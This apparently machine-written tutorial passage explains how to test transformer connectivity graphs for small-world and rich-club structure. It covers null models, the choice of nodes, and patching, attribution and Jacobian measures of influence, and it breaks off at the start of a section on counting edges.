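# Testing transformer connectivity graphs for small-world and rich-club structure

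## What it means to call a transformer small-world or rich-club

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. "Small-world" and "rich-club" are terms from network science, which studies how a system's pattern of links relates to the way it works. A small-world network combines tight local clusters with short routes between distant members. In a rich-club network, the members with the most links also link heavily to one another. Researchers have used both ideas to describe the Internet, scientific co-authorship and the wiring of brains.

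To apply these concepts to a transformer, researchers treat its internal parts as members of a network and measure how strongly each part affects the others. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a short paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes doing this systematically with methods from network neuroscience. Whether the result would reveal anything about a model depends largely on what it is compared with, because a transformer's design imposes a good deal of structure before training.

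### The transformer as a graph

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a set of attention heads working in parallel first carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP block, then transforms the information at each token separately. The units inside an MLP block are called neurons.

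Each stage computes something from the list of numbers and adds the result back, so the list becomes a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. They say that a head "reads from" the stream and "writes to" it. Each addition stays in the total unless a later one cancels it, so a head in layer 2 can affect a head in layer 40 directly, without the layers between them relaying anything. Within one pass through the model, influence runs only from components computed earlier to components computed later. This rule is the layer order, and it means that two heads in the same layer can't affect each other, because both read the stream before either writes to it.

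A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges. In a transformer graph, each node is a component: an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron, or a learned feature (a pattern of activity that researchers extract with a second, specially trained network). Edges can have a direction and a strength. The number of edges at a node is its degree, and a node whose degree passes a stated cut-off is a hub. Density is the share of possible edges that are present, so it depends on which edges are counted as possible. A model with twelve layers of twelve heads has 20,592 ordered pairs of heads, but a head can influence only heads in later layers, which leaves 9,504 pairs. A graph with a density of 10% when all pairs are counted has a density of about 22% when only those 9,504 are counted.

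### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

Two people can draw very different graphs of the same model because an edge can stand for different things. Neuroscientists met this problem first, and in *Brain connectivity*, Sporns (2007) describes three meanings of an edge, a distinction he credits to Karl Friston.

Structural connectivity is the physical wiring, which in a brain means synapses and fibre pathways. The counterpart in a transformer is its weights, which are fixed after training. For example, one can compare the directions in which an early head writes to the residual stream with the directions from which a later head reads. A large overlap gives a strong edge. This comparison uses no text, so the result is the same for every prompt, but it only shows what could pass between the two heads.

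Functional connectivity is a statistical relation between the activity of two parts. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, stress that it involves no commitment about what caused the relation. In a transformer one could record two heads over thousands of prompts and correlate their activations. Suppose both heads sit in the same layer and both respond to quotation marks. Their correlation may be nearly perfect although neither can affect the other, so a functional graph can contain edges that the architecture makes impossible as influences. (Some functional measures do have a direction. Granger causality, which Friston and colleagues class as functional, tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict the future of another. The term is used here for the undirected kind.)

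Effective connectivity is the directed influence of one part on another. The standard way to measure it in a transformer is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", takes one head's activation from the second run, inserts it into the first, and measures how much a later head changes. The size of that change is the strength of the edge between the two heads. Derivatives can approximate it with less computation, but they describe the response to a very small change in the activation rather than a full substitution.

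Effective connectivity is much easier to measure in a transformer than in a brain. Neuroscientists usually infer it by fitting a model of hidden neural activity to indirect recordings, whereas researchers can inspect and replace every activation in a transformer. The measurement still depends on the prompts, and the three kinds of graph may disagree. *A Path Already Walked* gives the example of fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning may change the model's behaviour while leaving most of the weights almost unchanged. In that case, an audit of the structural graph would miss a shift that an effective graph might show.

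### Small worlds

The modern small-world idea comes from Watts and Strogatz (1998), in *Collective dynamics of ‘small-world’ networks*. They began with a ring of nodes, each connected only to its nearest neighbours. Such a ring is highly clustered, meaning that two neighbours of the same node are often neighbours of each other. Paths between distant nodes are long because they have to follow the ring. Watts and Strogatz then went round the ring and, with a set probability, moved one end of each edge to a random node.

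Moving just a handful of edges made the average route almost as short as in a fully random network, because each moved edge was a short cut for the two nodes it joined and for everything near them. Clustering hardly fell, because losing a few local edges makes little difference to most neighbourhoods. Networks in this middle range, with the clustering of a ring and routes nearly as short as those of a random graph, are small worlds.

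Watts and Strogatz then looked for the pattern in three real networks and found it in all of them. In the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, two neighbours of a neuron were linked 28% of the time, against 5% in random graphs with as many nodes and edges. The average shortest path between neurons was 2.65 steps, against 2.25 in the random graphs. The other two networks were film actors, linked if they had appeared in a film together, and the power grid of the western United States. Watts and Strogatz suspected that many large, sparse networks share the pattern. Since it appears in networks as different as power grids and film casts, it is rather weak evidence of what any one network does.

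Their simulations also gave some reason to think the pattern mattered. An infectious disease spread much faster through a small world than around a ring, and the time it took to reach everyone closely followed the average route length. But every edge there carried the infection with the same probability. A transformer's edges differ greatly in strength, and which of them matter varies with the prompt, so we can't assume the result applies to transformers without testing it.

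### Rich clubs and null models

Zhou and Mondragón (2004), in *The Rich-Club Phenomenon In The Internet Topology*, studied the Internet as a graph of 11,461 "autonomous systems", the separately run networks that make it up. Among the 1% of systems with the most links, 32% of the possible links between them existed, compared with 5% in the Barabási–Albert model, a standard computer model of growing networks. Zhou and Mondragón called this group a rich club.

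Part of the gap between 32% and 5% may reflect how many links the hubs had, rather than any special tendency of hubs to link to each other. In the same study, the busiest node in the real Internet had 2,432 links, while the busiest in the Barabási–Albert network had 329. Nodes with thousands of links will be linked to one another more often than nodes with hundreds, even if links are placed at random.

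Colizza, Flammini and colleagues (2006) showed in *Detecting rich-club ordering in complex networks* that density among the best-connected nodes rises with the degree cut-off even in a purely random graph, so the rise alone is not evidence of a rich club. They therefore compared each network with random networks in which every node keeps its degree. By that test, a network of physicists who had written papers together had a rich club, but the Internet did not, because its hubs had fewer links to one another than expected by chance. Colizza and colleagues suggested that the Internet's backbone consists of a few links with very high traffic, which a count of links cannot identify.

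The same network thus had a rich club by one comparison and lacked one by another because the two comparisons used different null models, though both measured the same phenomenon. A null model is a set of random graphs that share stated properties with the real graph and are otherwise arbitrary. Watts and Strogatz kept only the number of nodes and the average number of edges per node. A degree-preserving null model, the kind that Colizza and colleagues used, also keeps every node's degree. Sporns notes that no single null model is the correct one, since each holds a different set of properties fixed. A comparison can reveal only properties that the null model leaves free, and even those may have a dull explanation.

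### What layers can produce without training

Small-world or rich-club structure in a transformer may simply result from its layers. Layer order rules out many edges, and if influence also tends to be stronger between nearby layers, the two together can produce clustering and a core of hubs even in an untrained network.

A toy network has 48 layers with twelve heads in each. Any two heads one or two layers apart are linked with probability one half, no other heads are linked, and direction is ignored. Two neighbours of the same head are then linked about 20% of the time, because they tend to be close to each other as well. If the same number of links were placed at random among all pairs of heads, regardless of layer, the figure would be about 4%. Clustering is nearly five times the random value, even though the links are random apart from the restriction to nearby layers.

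This toy network is not yet a small world, because a route from the first layer to the last takes at least 24 steps. But the residual stream lets heads affect layers far ahead, so a real transformer can also have long-range edges. Adding a few of these at random would shorten the routes, much as moving edges did on the ring. Watts and Strogatz built small worlds in essentially this way, with mostly local edges and a few long-range ones.

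A rich club can arise in a similar way. Suppose chance links heads up to sixteen layers apart, with the same low probability for every such pair. Heads in the middle of the network end up with the most links, because they have possible partners on both sides, while heads in the first or last layer have them on only one. The middle heads are also close enough to link to one another. By a rough calculation, the density of edges among the heads of the middle sixteen layers is about a sixth higher than in a shuffle that keeps every head's degree but ignores the layers. Correcting for degree, which removed the Internet's rich club, would therefore not remove this one.

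Methods from brain research don't readily prevent this problem. Friston and colleagues point out that coupling between brain regions is largely reciprocal, so a shuffle designed for brain networks doesn't preserve layer order. Applied to a transformer, it would create edges that run backwards or join heads in the same layer. The random graphs would then differ from the real one in ways unrelated to training, making any gap between them hard to interpret. A fairer comparison uses an architecture-preserving null model, which contains only edges that layer order allows. A stricter version also preserves the layer-pair density, the share of possible edges present between each pair of layers. This constraint would remove the effect in both toy networks.

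### The 2026 proposal

*A Path Already Walked* belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers in this field first studied single neurons, then attention heads, and then circuits, which are small groups of components that carry out a task together. More recently, they have built attribution graphs, which map the estimated effects of learned features on one another for a single prompt. The paper argues that these researchers already draw graphs but lack the practices that network neuroscientists developed for making claims about graphs. It does not argue that transformers resemble brains.

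The paper's central requirement is a "graph contract", in which anyone who makes a claim about a transformer's network structure declares which components are the nodes, how measured effects become edges, which prompts were used, what null model applies, and which aspect of the model's behaviour the graph is supposed to predict. Without this declaration, according to the paper, such claims "mainly report preprocessing choices". The paper also gives each of its eight proposed tests a failure criterion, so that a result can count against the idea.

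It reports no transformer experiments. It gives the small-world and rich-club tests its highest priority label, "direct", which describes how easily the method transfers from neuroscience, not whether the claims are true. Others have begun to take measurements. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026), for example, relates small-world connectivity to reasoning performance.

The hope behind the small-world test is to find distributed routing, with information travelling along many paths through many components as models grow wider. Studying components one at a time would then miss much of what matters. Evidence of distributed routing would bear on practical questions, such as how models refuse harmful requests. Some research traces refusal to a single direction in a model's activations, and *A Path Already Walked* suggests that whether a mechanism is concentrated like this or distributed can be treated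 as a question about the shape of the graph. That is plausible for effective connectivity. High clustering and short routes in a functional graph would be much weaker evidence about routing, since correlated heads need not pass anything to each other.

Researchers hope to learn about redundancy among important heads from the rich-club test. When they disable a head, a model sometimes recovers because other heads take over its work. If the heads that take over also form a densely linked core, the core might help explain the recovery. However, Zhou and Mondragón thought that a rich club would give the Internet many alternative routes but that losing a few of its members could break the network apart. A dense core among a model's important heads is compatible with either outcome, so researchers have to disable the heads to find out which occurs.

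## Choosing the components and measuring their influence on one another

The first entry in a graph contract lists the components used as nodes. This choice can change the size of the graph by a factor of thousands. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, has 16 layers. The table gives the number of components of each kind in this model, and the number of pairs in which one component is in an earlier layer than the other.

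| Component | Number in the model | Pairs in different layers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 16 | 120 |
| Attention head | 512 | 122,880 |
| Neuron | 131,072 | about 8 billion |
| Learned feature | 1,048,576 | about 515 billion |

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) extracted 65,536 features per layer, shown in the last row. They chose that number, whereas the model's design fixes the other three.

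### Heads, MLP blocks, neurons and features

A graph of only sixteen MLP blocks is too small for clustering or a rich club to mean much, so MLP blocks are mainly useful as additions to a graph of heads. But an MLP block contains thousands of neurons and may become a hub just because of its size. The possible edges depend on the model. In Llama, an MLP block reads the residual stream after the heads in its layer write to it, so those heads can affect the block. In the Pythia models, which many interpretability researchers use, the heads and the MLP block in a layer read the stream at the same point, so they can't affect each other.

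Attention heads are the usual compromise, because a small model has few enough to test every pair. But each head takes several inputs. It compares a query from the current token with a key from each token so far to determine where to attend, then copies a value from the tokens it attends to. An earlier head can therefore change where a later head attends or what it copies, and a graph with one node per head combines both effects in a single edge. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) instead treat each head's query, key, value and output as separate nodes.

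Many recent models complicate this by using grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. Llama-3.2-1B has 32 heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads use each set. Replacing a shared key changes where all four attend, so the resulting edge belongs to the group rather than to any one head. Replacing a head's output doesn't cause this problem, because outputs remain separate. For keys and values, a researcher can give each head its own copy during the experiment and change one copy at a time, or make each shared set a node. Even with separate copies, the four heads' keys and values are computed with the same weights, so the heads will tend to have similar incoming edges. A triangle between two earlier heads and one member of the group may then be repeated for the other three members, and these four triangles are weaker evidence than four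 independent ones.

Using neurons as nodes gives a more detailed graph, but Kramár and colleagues point to growing evidence that single neurons don't correspond to meaningful units. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, an edge between two neurons may combine several relationships.

Learned features are an attempt to separate those things. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. A transcoder learns to use such features to compute an MLP block's output from its input. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) prefer transcoders because sparse autoencoders don't cleanly expose the causal relations between features. They worked with Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, and allowed 48 active features per token in each layer. That makes about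 1,600 active features per token and 16,000 for a ten-token prompt, so even a sparse dictionary yields a large graph.

The transcoders that Draye and colleagues trained account for roughly 70% to 80% of the variance in the output of the MLP blocks, so the extracted features miss some of what the blocks compute. The features can also vary with the dictionary. A trained model's heads and neurons are fixed, but a second dictionary trained on the same model may contain different features. *A Path Already Walked* cites two papers from 2025, one reporting that sparse autoencoders can be inconsistent across runs and the other that they may not find a canonical set of units. A hub in a feature graph could therefore be a product of one particular dictionary. Researchers can check for this by training several dictionaries and recomputing the statistic for each. Draye and colleagues trained theirs in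 17 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, so training five for a model of this size would take about three and a half days.

The order of heads and neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so if the model itself is retrained, head 7 of layer 5 in one run need not correspond to the head with the same label in the next. One can compare the statistics of graphs from different training runs but can't match their nodes by label.

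Duplicate features can also inflate measured clustering. Draye and colleagues note that similar features often emerge in several layers, so attribution graphs contain many nodes for the same concept. If five near-copies each receive input from the copies before them, they form a tight cluster, even though the model may only be carrying one piece of information forward. A cross-layer transcoder reduces this duplication by letting one feature contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers.

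Researchers can also merge existing features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an automatic way to group them into "supernodes", which works for neurons and for features from either kind of transcoder. The method ignores each feature's layer and token position, so a supernode may span several layers, and two supernodes may influence each other. Such groups may make a graph easier to read, but they break the layer order that an architecture-preserving null model relies on.

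A researcher must also choose whether to treat a component as one node or as a separate node at each token position. Kramár and colleagues use separate nodes, which suits the study of a single prompt. Comparing prompts of different lengths usually requires one node per component, with the influences combined over positions by a stated rule such as the mean.

### Removing or replacing an activation

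The simplest way to test a component's influence is to remove it. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. If the component never outputs zero in normal use, later components then receive inputs unlike any in training, and the change in their outputs may reflect the unusual input more than the lost information. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average activation over many prompts. This preserves what the prompts have in common, but the model may never produce that average itself. Resample ablation uses the component's activation from another real input, and activation patching is the version in which the researcher chooses that input to differ in a particular respect.

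The choice of replacement can determine whether a component appears influential. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) reports an experiment on GPT-2 with prompts that call for a number. Corrupting the input to two heads made the model less likely to answer with a number, but patching in activations from a prompt with a different number had no such effect. One explanation is that these heads help the model recognise that a number is due without specifying which one. They would look influential in a graph built by corrupting inputs, but irrelevant in one built by patching between prompts with different numbers.

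For a component $n$, Kramár and colleagues write the effect of a patch as

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(M(x_{\text{clean}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{noise}}))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(M(x_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the original prompt, $x_{\text{noise}}$ is the prompt that supplies the replacement activation, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer. One can also reverse the procedure by putting an activation from $x_{\text{clean}}$ into a run on $x_{\text{noise}}$. The first version tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, and the reversed version tests whether it is sufficient. The two may give different results.

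This formula scores a node. Scoring an edge requires measuring the patch's effect on a particular later component, and that effect depends on whether the components in between are held fixed or can change in response to the patch.

### Direct and total effects

In a model with heads A, B and C in successive layers, a one-unit change in A's output might change B's by 0.8, and a one-unit change in B's output might change C's by 0.5, with no direct effect of A on C. A graph of direct effects is then a chain with two edges, A to B and B to C. But if a researcher patches A to change its output by one unit and lets everything after it respond, C's output changes by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A graph of total effects therefore has a third edge, from A to C, which makes it a triangle and raises clustering from zero to its maximum, even though the model is the same.

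Longer chains make this worse. Ten heads in a chain have nine direct edges, and the average distance between two heads is about 3.7 steps. Measuring total effects can produce 45 edges, so that every distance is one step and all of a head's neighbours are linked to one another. Both changes make the graph look more like a small world. A better null model would not solve the problem. In a graph made of many such chains, a shuffle that keeps every degree and every layer-pair density scatters the extra edges, and most of them no longer close triangles. The real graph would therefore look more like a small world than even the strict architecture-preserving null, simply because its edges measure total effects.

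Total effects can hide edges too. If A also had a direct effect of −0.4 on C, the direct and indirect effects would cancel, and patching A would leave C unchanged.

When responses are linear and each component has a single number as its output, the relation between the two kinds of effect is exact. Let $D$ be the matrix of direct effects and $T$ the matrix of total effects. Then

$$T = D + D^2 + D^3 + \dots$$

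The term $D^2$ collects the routes with one intermediate component, $D^3$ those with two, and the sum ends because layer order limits the length of a route. So $D = I - (I + T)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and one could in principle recover direct effects from total ones. It's safer to measure direct effects from the start, because the formula fails for real components, which have many-dimensional outputs and non-linear responses, and also fails if the total effects have been converted to absolute values.

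The literature doesn't use "direct effect" and "total effect" consistently. *HydraHead* (2026), which applies activation patching to attention heads, says the method measures "direct effect on the output" and that all other components keep their original values. Kramár and colleagues define activation patching so that later components recompute after the patch, which gives a total effect. Readers therefore need to check which components the experimenters held fixed, rather than rely on the name of the effect.

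### Path patching

Path patching isolates a direct effect by holding the alternatives still. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* gives it a general form, and *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) sets out a version for attention heads in detail. That study examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The procedure takes four runs of the model:

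1. Run the model on the replacement prompt and store every activation.
2. Do the same for the original prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sending head's activation taken from the replacement prompt and all other heads held at their stored values. Record what the receiving head would have computed from its altered input.
4. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver changed, to the recorded value. Let everything after it respond, and measure the output.

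Holding the heads fixed in the third run cuts every route that passes through another head. The MLP blocks still recompute, so a route from the sender through an MLP block to the receiver counts as direct. This suits a graph whose only nodes are heads. If MLP blocks are also nodes, the researcher should hold them fixed too, as Kramár and colleagues do when they define the effect of an edge. Whether an effect is direct depends on the choice of nodes, because the experiment has to hold fixed every node between the sender and the receiver.

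Edge strength could be either how much the sender changes the receiver, measured in the third run, or how much that change affects the answer, measured in the fourth. A head could change a later head considerably in ways that are irrelevant to the prompt's task. *Interpretability in the Wild* uses the effect on the answer, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts, because the paper was meant to explain one behaviour. For a claim about how the whole model routes information, the change in the receiver is probably the better choice, since it includes effects that are irrelevant to a single task.

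### Attribution patching

Patching needs a separate run for every intervention. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear estimate,

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{noise}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

which is the difference between the two activations multiplied by the slope of the output measure at the original activation. Two forward runs and one backward run (the calculation that produces the slopes) give estimates for every component at once.

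Kramár and colleagues identify two main reasons the estimate can miss large effects. One is saturation. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is ahead by 8. The head then gives that token 99.97% of its attention, and the slope of attention with respect to score is almost zero. If a patch puts the first token's score 2 behind, its attention falls by 88 percentage points, but the linear estimate predicts a fall of about a third of a point. The head's query therefore appears to have almost no influence, even though it controls where the head attends.

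The other reason is that direct and indirect effects can cancel each other. If a component has a direct effect of 1.00 on the output and an indirect effect of −0.95, its total effect is 0.05. A 5% error in the indirect effect can reduce the estimated total to 0.0025, a twentieth of its true value.

The corrected method, AtP*, handles saturation by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only for the later computation. It also repeats the backward pass, blocking one layer each time, so that opposing effects along different paths don't always cancel out. In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most influential components with less computation than the other fast methods compared, and the corrections generally improved it. The saturation correction accounted for most of the improvement on attention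 components.

The method extends to edges, where the estimate combines the change that the sender writes into the residual stream with the slope at the receiver's input. Cancellation matters less here because separate edges already keep the routes apart, and Kramár and colleagues leave the correction for it out of the version they recommend for edges. Saturation still matters because it would remove edges mainly from heads that attend very sharply, which could lower the degree of the heads that a rich-club analysis is meant to find.

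Their evidence is also somewhat narrower than a graph study needs. They tested how well the estimates rank single components by their effect on the output, but they present no evidence on how closely the estimated sizes match the true ones. They also didn't assess false positives, because they expected users to verify the top candidates by real patching, which nobody does for every edge in a large graph. The evidence gives more support to a graph that keeps the top-ranked edges than to one that uses the estimates as weights, although they tested the ranking on components rather than edges.

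### How attribution graphs are made

When the nodes are learned features, researchers usually build an attribution graph. They first replace each MLP block with a transcoder. Since a transcoder reproduces its block imperfectly, they add back the difference between the two outputs as a fixed correction. The altered model then gives the same output as the original, but only on the prompt being studied, because the corrections are specific to that input (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

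They then freeze the parts that make the model non-linear. The attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps stay at the values they had on the prompt, and each feature that was active stays active. What remains is a linear system, in which every contribution is a simple product. Yang and colleagues write the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ as

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \, \big(d_s^{\top} J\, e_t\big)$$

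where $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_s$ is the direction in which it writes, $e_t$ is the direction from which the target reads, and $J$ describes how the frozen model carries a signal from one place to the other. The part in brackets is called the virtual weight. All the edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function, so the graph gives a complete account of that input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a source writes to several layers, and Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, sum the contributions over those layers.

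These edges are direct effects, provided that no MLP block carries signals between features. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) studies how further training in reasoning changes a model, so its features describe only the difference between the two versions, and the original MLP blocks still carry signals. Its edges therefore combine direct and indirect effects, and clustering in such a graph isn't comparable with clustering in a standard attribution graph.

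The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, one for each layer and token position. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the graph takes the correction as a fixed input. In the real model, earlier components contributed to it, so the graph is missing some routes and may make components look farther apart than they are. An error node also combines everything its transcoder failed to capture, which may give it many strong outgoing edges, so counting it as a hub would be a mistake. One can keep error nodes in the graph to show how much remains unexplained, leave them out of any list of hubs, and report the statistics with and without them.

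Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for their transcoders. The replacement score is the share of influence from prompt to output that travels through features without passing through error nodes. Completeness is the share of input to the graph's nodes, weighted by each node's importance, that comes from features or tokens. The replacement score is lower because a whole route is excluded if it contains even one error node. It is also more relevant to path lengths.

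Freezing attention leaves a larger gap, because the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended where it did. Draye and colleagues list this among the limitations of their library. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace these reasons in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using a method called ACC++. For a head that attends from one token to another, they split the residual stream into the contributions of earlier components, then remove the most important contributions one by one until the attention falls below a set level. The removed contributions become the edges. ACC++ needs one run of the model and no second prompt, but its edges represent only the causes of attention, not the content that heads copy.

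The same study shows how much changing the edge rule can alter a graph, even for the same model and task. On sentences like those in *Interpretability in the Wild*, an earlier version of the method produced graphs of Gemma-2 2B with an average of 688 nodes and 7,086 edges, while ACC++ produced 87 nodes and 215 edges. Edges per node fell from about ten to about two and a half.

### The Jacobian proxy

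*A Path Already Walked* proposes a measure that requires neither a second prompt nor a dictionary of features. For an upstream component $a$ and a downstream component $b$, it defines

$$EC_{a\to b} = \mathbb{E}_x \, \lVert J_{ba}(x) \rVert_F^2$$

The block Jacobian $J_{ba}(x)$ is a table of derivatives that shows how each number in $b$'s activation responds to a tiny change in each number in $a$'s. Its squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of its entries, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts. If we added very small, independent random nudges of equal variance to the numbers in $a$, the expected squared change in $b$ would be proportional to the squared norm.

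For a single neuron the formula becomes explicit. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two quantities, both computed from its input $x$. One is a gate $\phi(g)$, where $g = w_g^{\top}x$ and $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function. The other is $u = w_u^{\top}x$. The neuron's activation is $\phi(g)\,u$, and the product rule gives its gradient:

$$\nabla_x\big(\phi(g)\,u\big) = \phi'(g)\,u\,w_g + \phi(g)\,w_u$$

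The neuron has one output, so the Jacobian is a single row and its squared norm is the squared length of this vector. With $c = w_g^{\top}w_u$,

$$\lVert\nabla\rVert^2 = \phi'(g)^2u^2\lVert w_g\rVert^2 + 2\,\phi'(g)\,\phi(g)\,u\,c + \phi(g)^2\lVert w_u\rVert^2$$

The first term is the response through the gate, the middle term depends on how closely the two weight vectors align, and the last term is the response through the multiplied quantity. Together they give the neuron's sensitivity to its whole input. For an edge from one upstream component that writes in direction $v$, only the slope along $v$ matters, so the sensitivity becomes $\big(\phi'(g)\,u\,w_g^{\top}v + \phi(g)\,w_u^{\top}v\big)^2$. Multiplying this by the squared length of the neuron's output vector measures what the neuron passes on to the residual stream.

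The slope at one point may not predict the effect of a real replacement. Suppose $\phi$ is zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, and a neuron has $g = -1$ and $u = 2$. Its activation and every term in the formula are zero, so the edge strength is zero on that prompt. But a patch that raises $g$ to 3 would raise the activation to 6. The slope can also overstate an effect. A head's attention is most sensitive to a change in score when it is divided equally between two tokens. Shifting one token's score by 10 then changes its share of the attention by about 0.5, while the slope predicts a change of 2.5, which is impossible for a proportion.

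Another weakness of the Jacobian proxy is that it uses only the slope, whereas attribution patching multiplies the slope by an actual difference between activations. A component whose activation hardly varies between prompts can therefore have strong outgoing edges even though it transmits almost nothing. The proxy also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying a head's value vectors by ten and dividing the weights applied to them by ten doesn't change what the model computes, but it makes edges measured from those vectors a hundred times weaker. Scaling each derivative by the typical spread of the upstream activation would largely remove both problems.

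One can test how far the linear approximation holds. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, report that in GPT-2-style models the effects of interventions are close to linear within a limited range, and that slopes predict the effects of patches across layers and tokens. One of their criteria, which is easy to reuse, is that the effect of two small interventions made together should equal the sum of their separate effects. Where that fails, the Jacobian no longer describes a patch's effect.

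Derivatives can also measure either direct or total effects. Standard software for computing them sums the contributions along every route from $a$ to $b$, which gives the total effect. Unless the researcher blocks the routes through other nodes, a Jacobian graph will contain the same artificial triangles as a graph of total patching effects.

### The cost of every pair, and which measure to use

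GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. Measuring the influence within every pair, averaged over 200 pairs of prompts, takes 26,800 runs, which is modest for a model of this size. The third run of path patching can record the changes in every receiver at once, so each pair of prompts needs only one run for each of the 132 heads outside the last layer, plus two to store the activations. Measuring each head pair's effect on the answer requires a separate final run for every pair of prompts, which raises the total to about 1.9 million.

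Measuring influence directly is infeasible when the components are neurons. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each node once would take 2.7 billion runs, even before testing any pairs. Linear estimates avoid these runs but still produce a value for every pair. For neurons in a model of ordinary proportions with L layers, a table of the combined weights for all edges would be L − 1 times the size of the MLP weights. Measuring only a random sample of neurons takes less computation, but clustering and path length in a sample can differ considerably from those in the full graph. Size also limits feature graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* restricts attribution to the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

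For attention heads, path patching with activations from real prompts is the best choice when there is enough compute. In larger models, edge attribution patching, with the correction for saturated attention, can replace it. The researcher should then run path patching on a random sample of pairs, including some with estimates near zero, because checking only the strongest edges would not reveal edges that attribution patching wrongly scored near zero.

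Patching also suits whole MLP blocks, because there are few of them and Kramár and colleagues doubt that linear estimates work well for whole layers, where a replacement is a large change. For neurons, attribution patching is the practical option, and they recommend using it without corrections when testing neurons over many prompt pairs. The Jacobian proxy is appropriate for studying sensitivity itself, or when no suitable second prompt exists.

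For learned features, the edges of an attribution graph are the natural measure of influence because they are exact for the given prompt, though only within the frozen model. Changing some features in the original model, where attention is free to respond, tests whether the predicted effects also occur there.

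## Turning measured influences into a graph

Measuring the influence between every pair of components produces a table of numbers, often a separate table for each prompt. Before computing clustering or path length, a researcher has to decide which numbers count as edges, whether the edges have a direction, and how long each edge is. *A Path Already Walked* warns that thresholds, prompt selection and the treatment of direction can each change the result, so the graph contract should fix all three before anyone looks at a statistic.

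### Signs

Some measures of influence are never negative, such as the Jacobian proxy, which squares its derivatives, and the size of the change in a receiving head. Other measures can be positive or negative, such as an edge's effect on the answer or the weight of an edge in an attribution graph, where one feature can suppress another.

The simplest way to handle signed influences is to take their absolute values. Suppose A strengthens B, B strengthens C, and A directly weakens C. With absolute values, the three form a triangle, and clustering is at its maximum. If positive and negative edges go into separate graphs, the positive graph has two edges and the negative graph has one, so clustering is zero in both.

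*Complex network measures of brain connectivity* (Rubinov and Sporns, 2010) advises removing negative links from brain networks because the methods of the time could not handle them. In a transformer, this would discard every case of suppression. Absolute values are the better default for claims about how information travels, since a component that suppresses another still influences it. Separate graphs for positive and negative influences suit claims about components that reinforce one another, but paths in the negative graph are hard to interpret because two suppressing edges in a row have a positive combined effect.

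*Looking Inside LLMs* measures the similarity between heads by canonical correlation, which finds the combinations of each head's numbers that vary together most closely. These correlations are never negative. If each head had only one number, the measure would equal the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, so two heads whose numbers always moved in opposite directions would count as closely linked.

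### Prompts and token positions

If an edge raises the answer's score by 0.4 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.4 on the others, its average effect is zero. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 0.4. The contract therefore has to state whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging.

Pooling prompts can also create structure that no single prompt's graph contains. If one prompt's graph has only an edge from A to B, a second has only B to C, and a third has only A to C, none of them has any clustering, but the pooled graph is a triangle. To avoid this, a researcher can build one graph per prompt, compute the statistic for each, and average the results.

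A graph built from one prompt may be unrepresentative. In *Modeling Transformers as complex networks to analyze learning dynamics*, Rocchetti (2025) followed the small model Pythia-14M through 143 training checkpoints using a single passage, the opening of a Harry Potter novel, so some of the changes in the graph may be specific to that passage.

Correlations can only be measured when activity varies, so functional graphs usually pool many inputs. *Looking Inside LLMs* averages each head's activity over the tokens of an answer and then compares heads across 400 questions. The averaging hides any relation between two heads that exists only from token to token within an answer.

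Merging token positions, like pooling prompts, can create paths that no influence follows. If head A affects head B only at the third token, and B affects head C only through its activity at the eighth, the merged graph still shows a path from A to C. Edge weights also depend on the merging rule. An influence of 0.6 at one position out of twenty, and zero at the rest, has a maximum of 0.6 but a mean of 0.03.

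### Counting the edges the architecture allows

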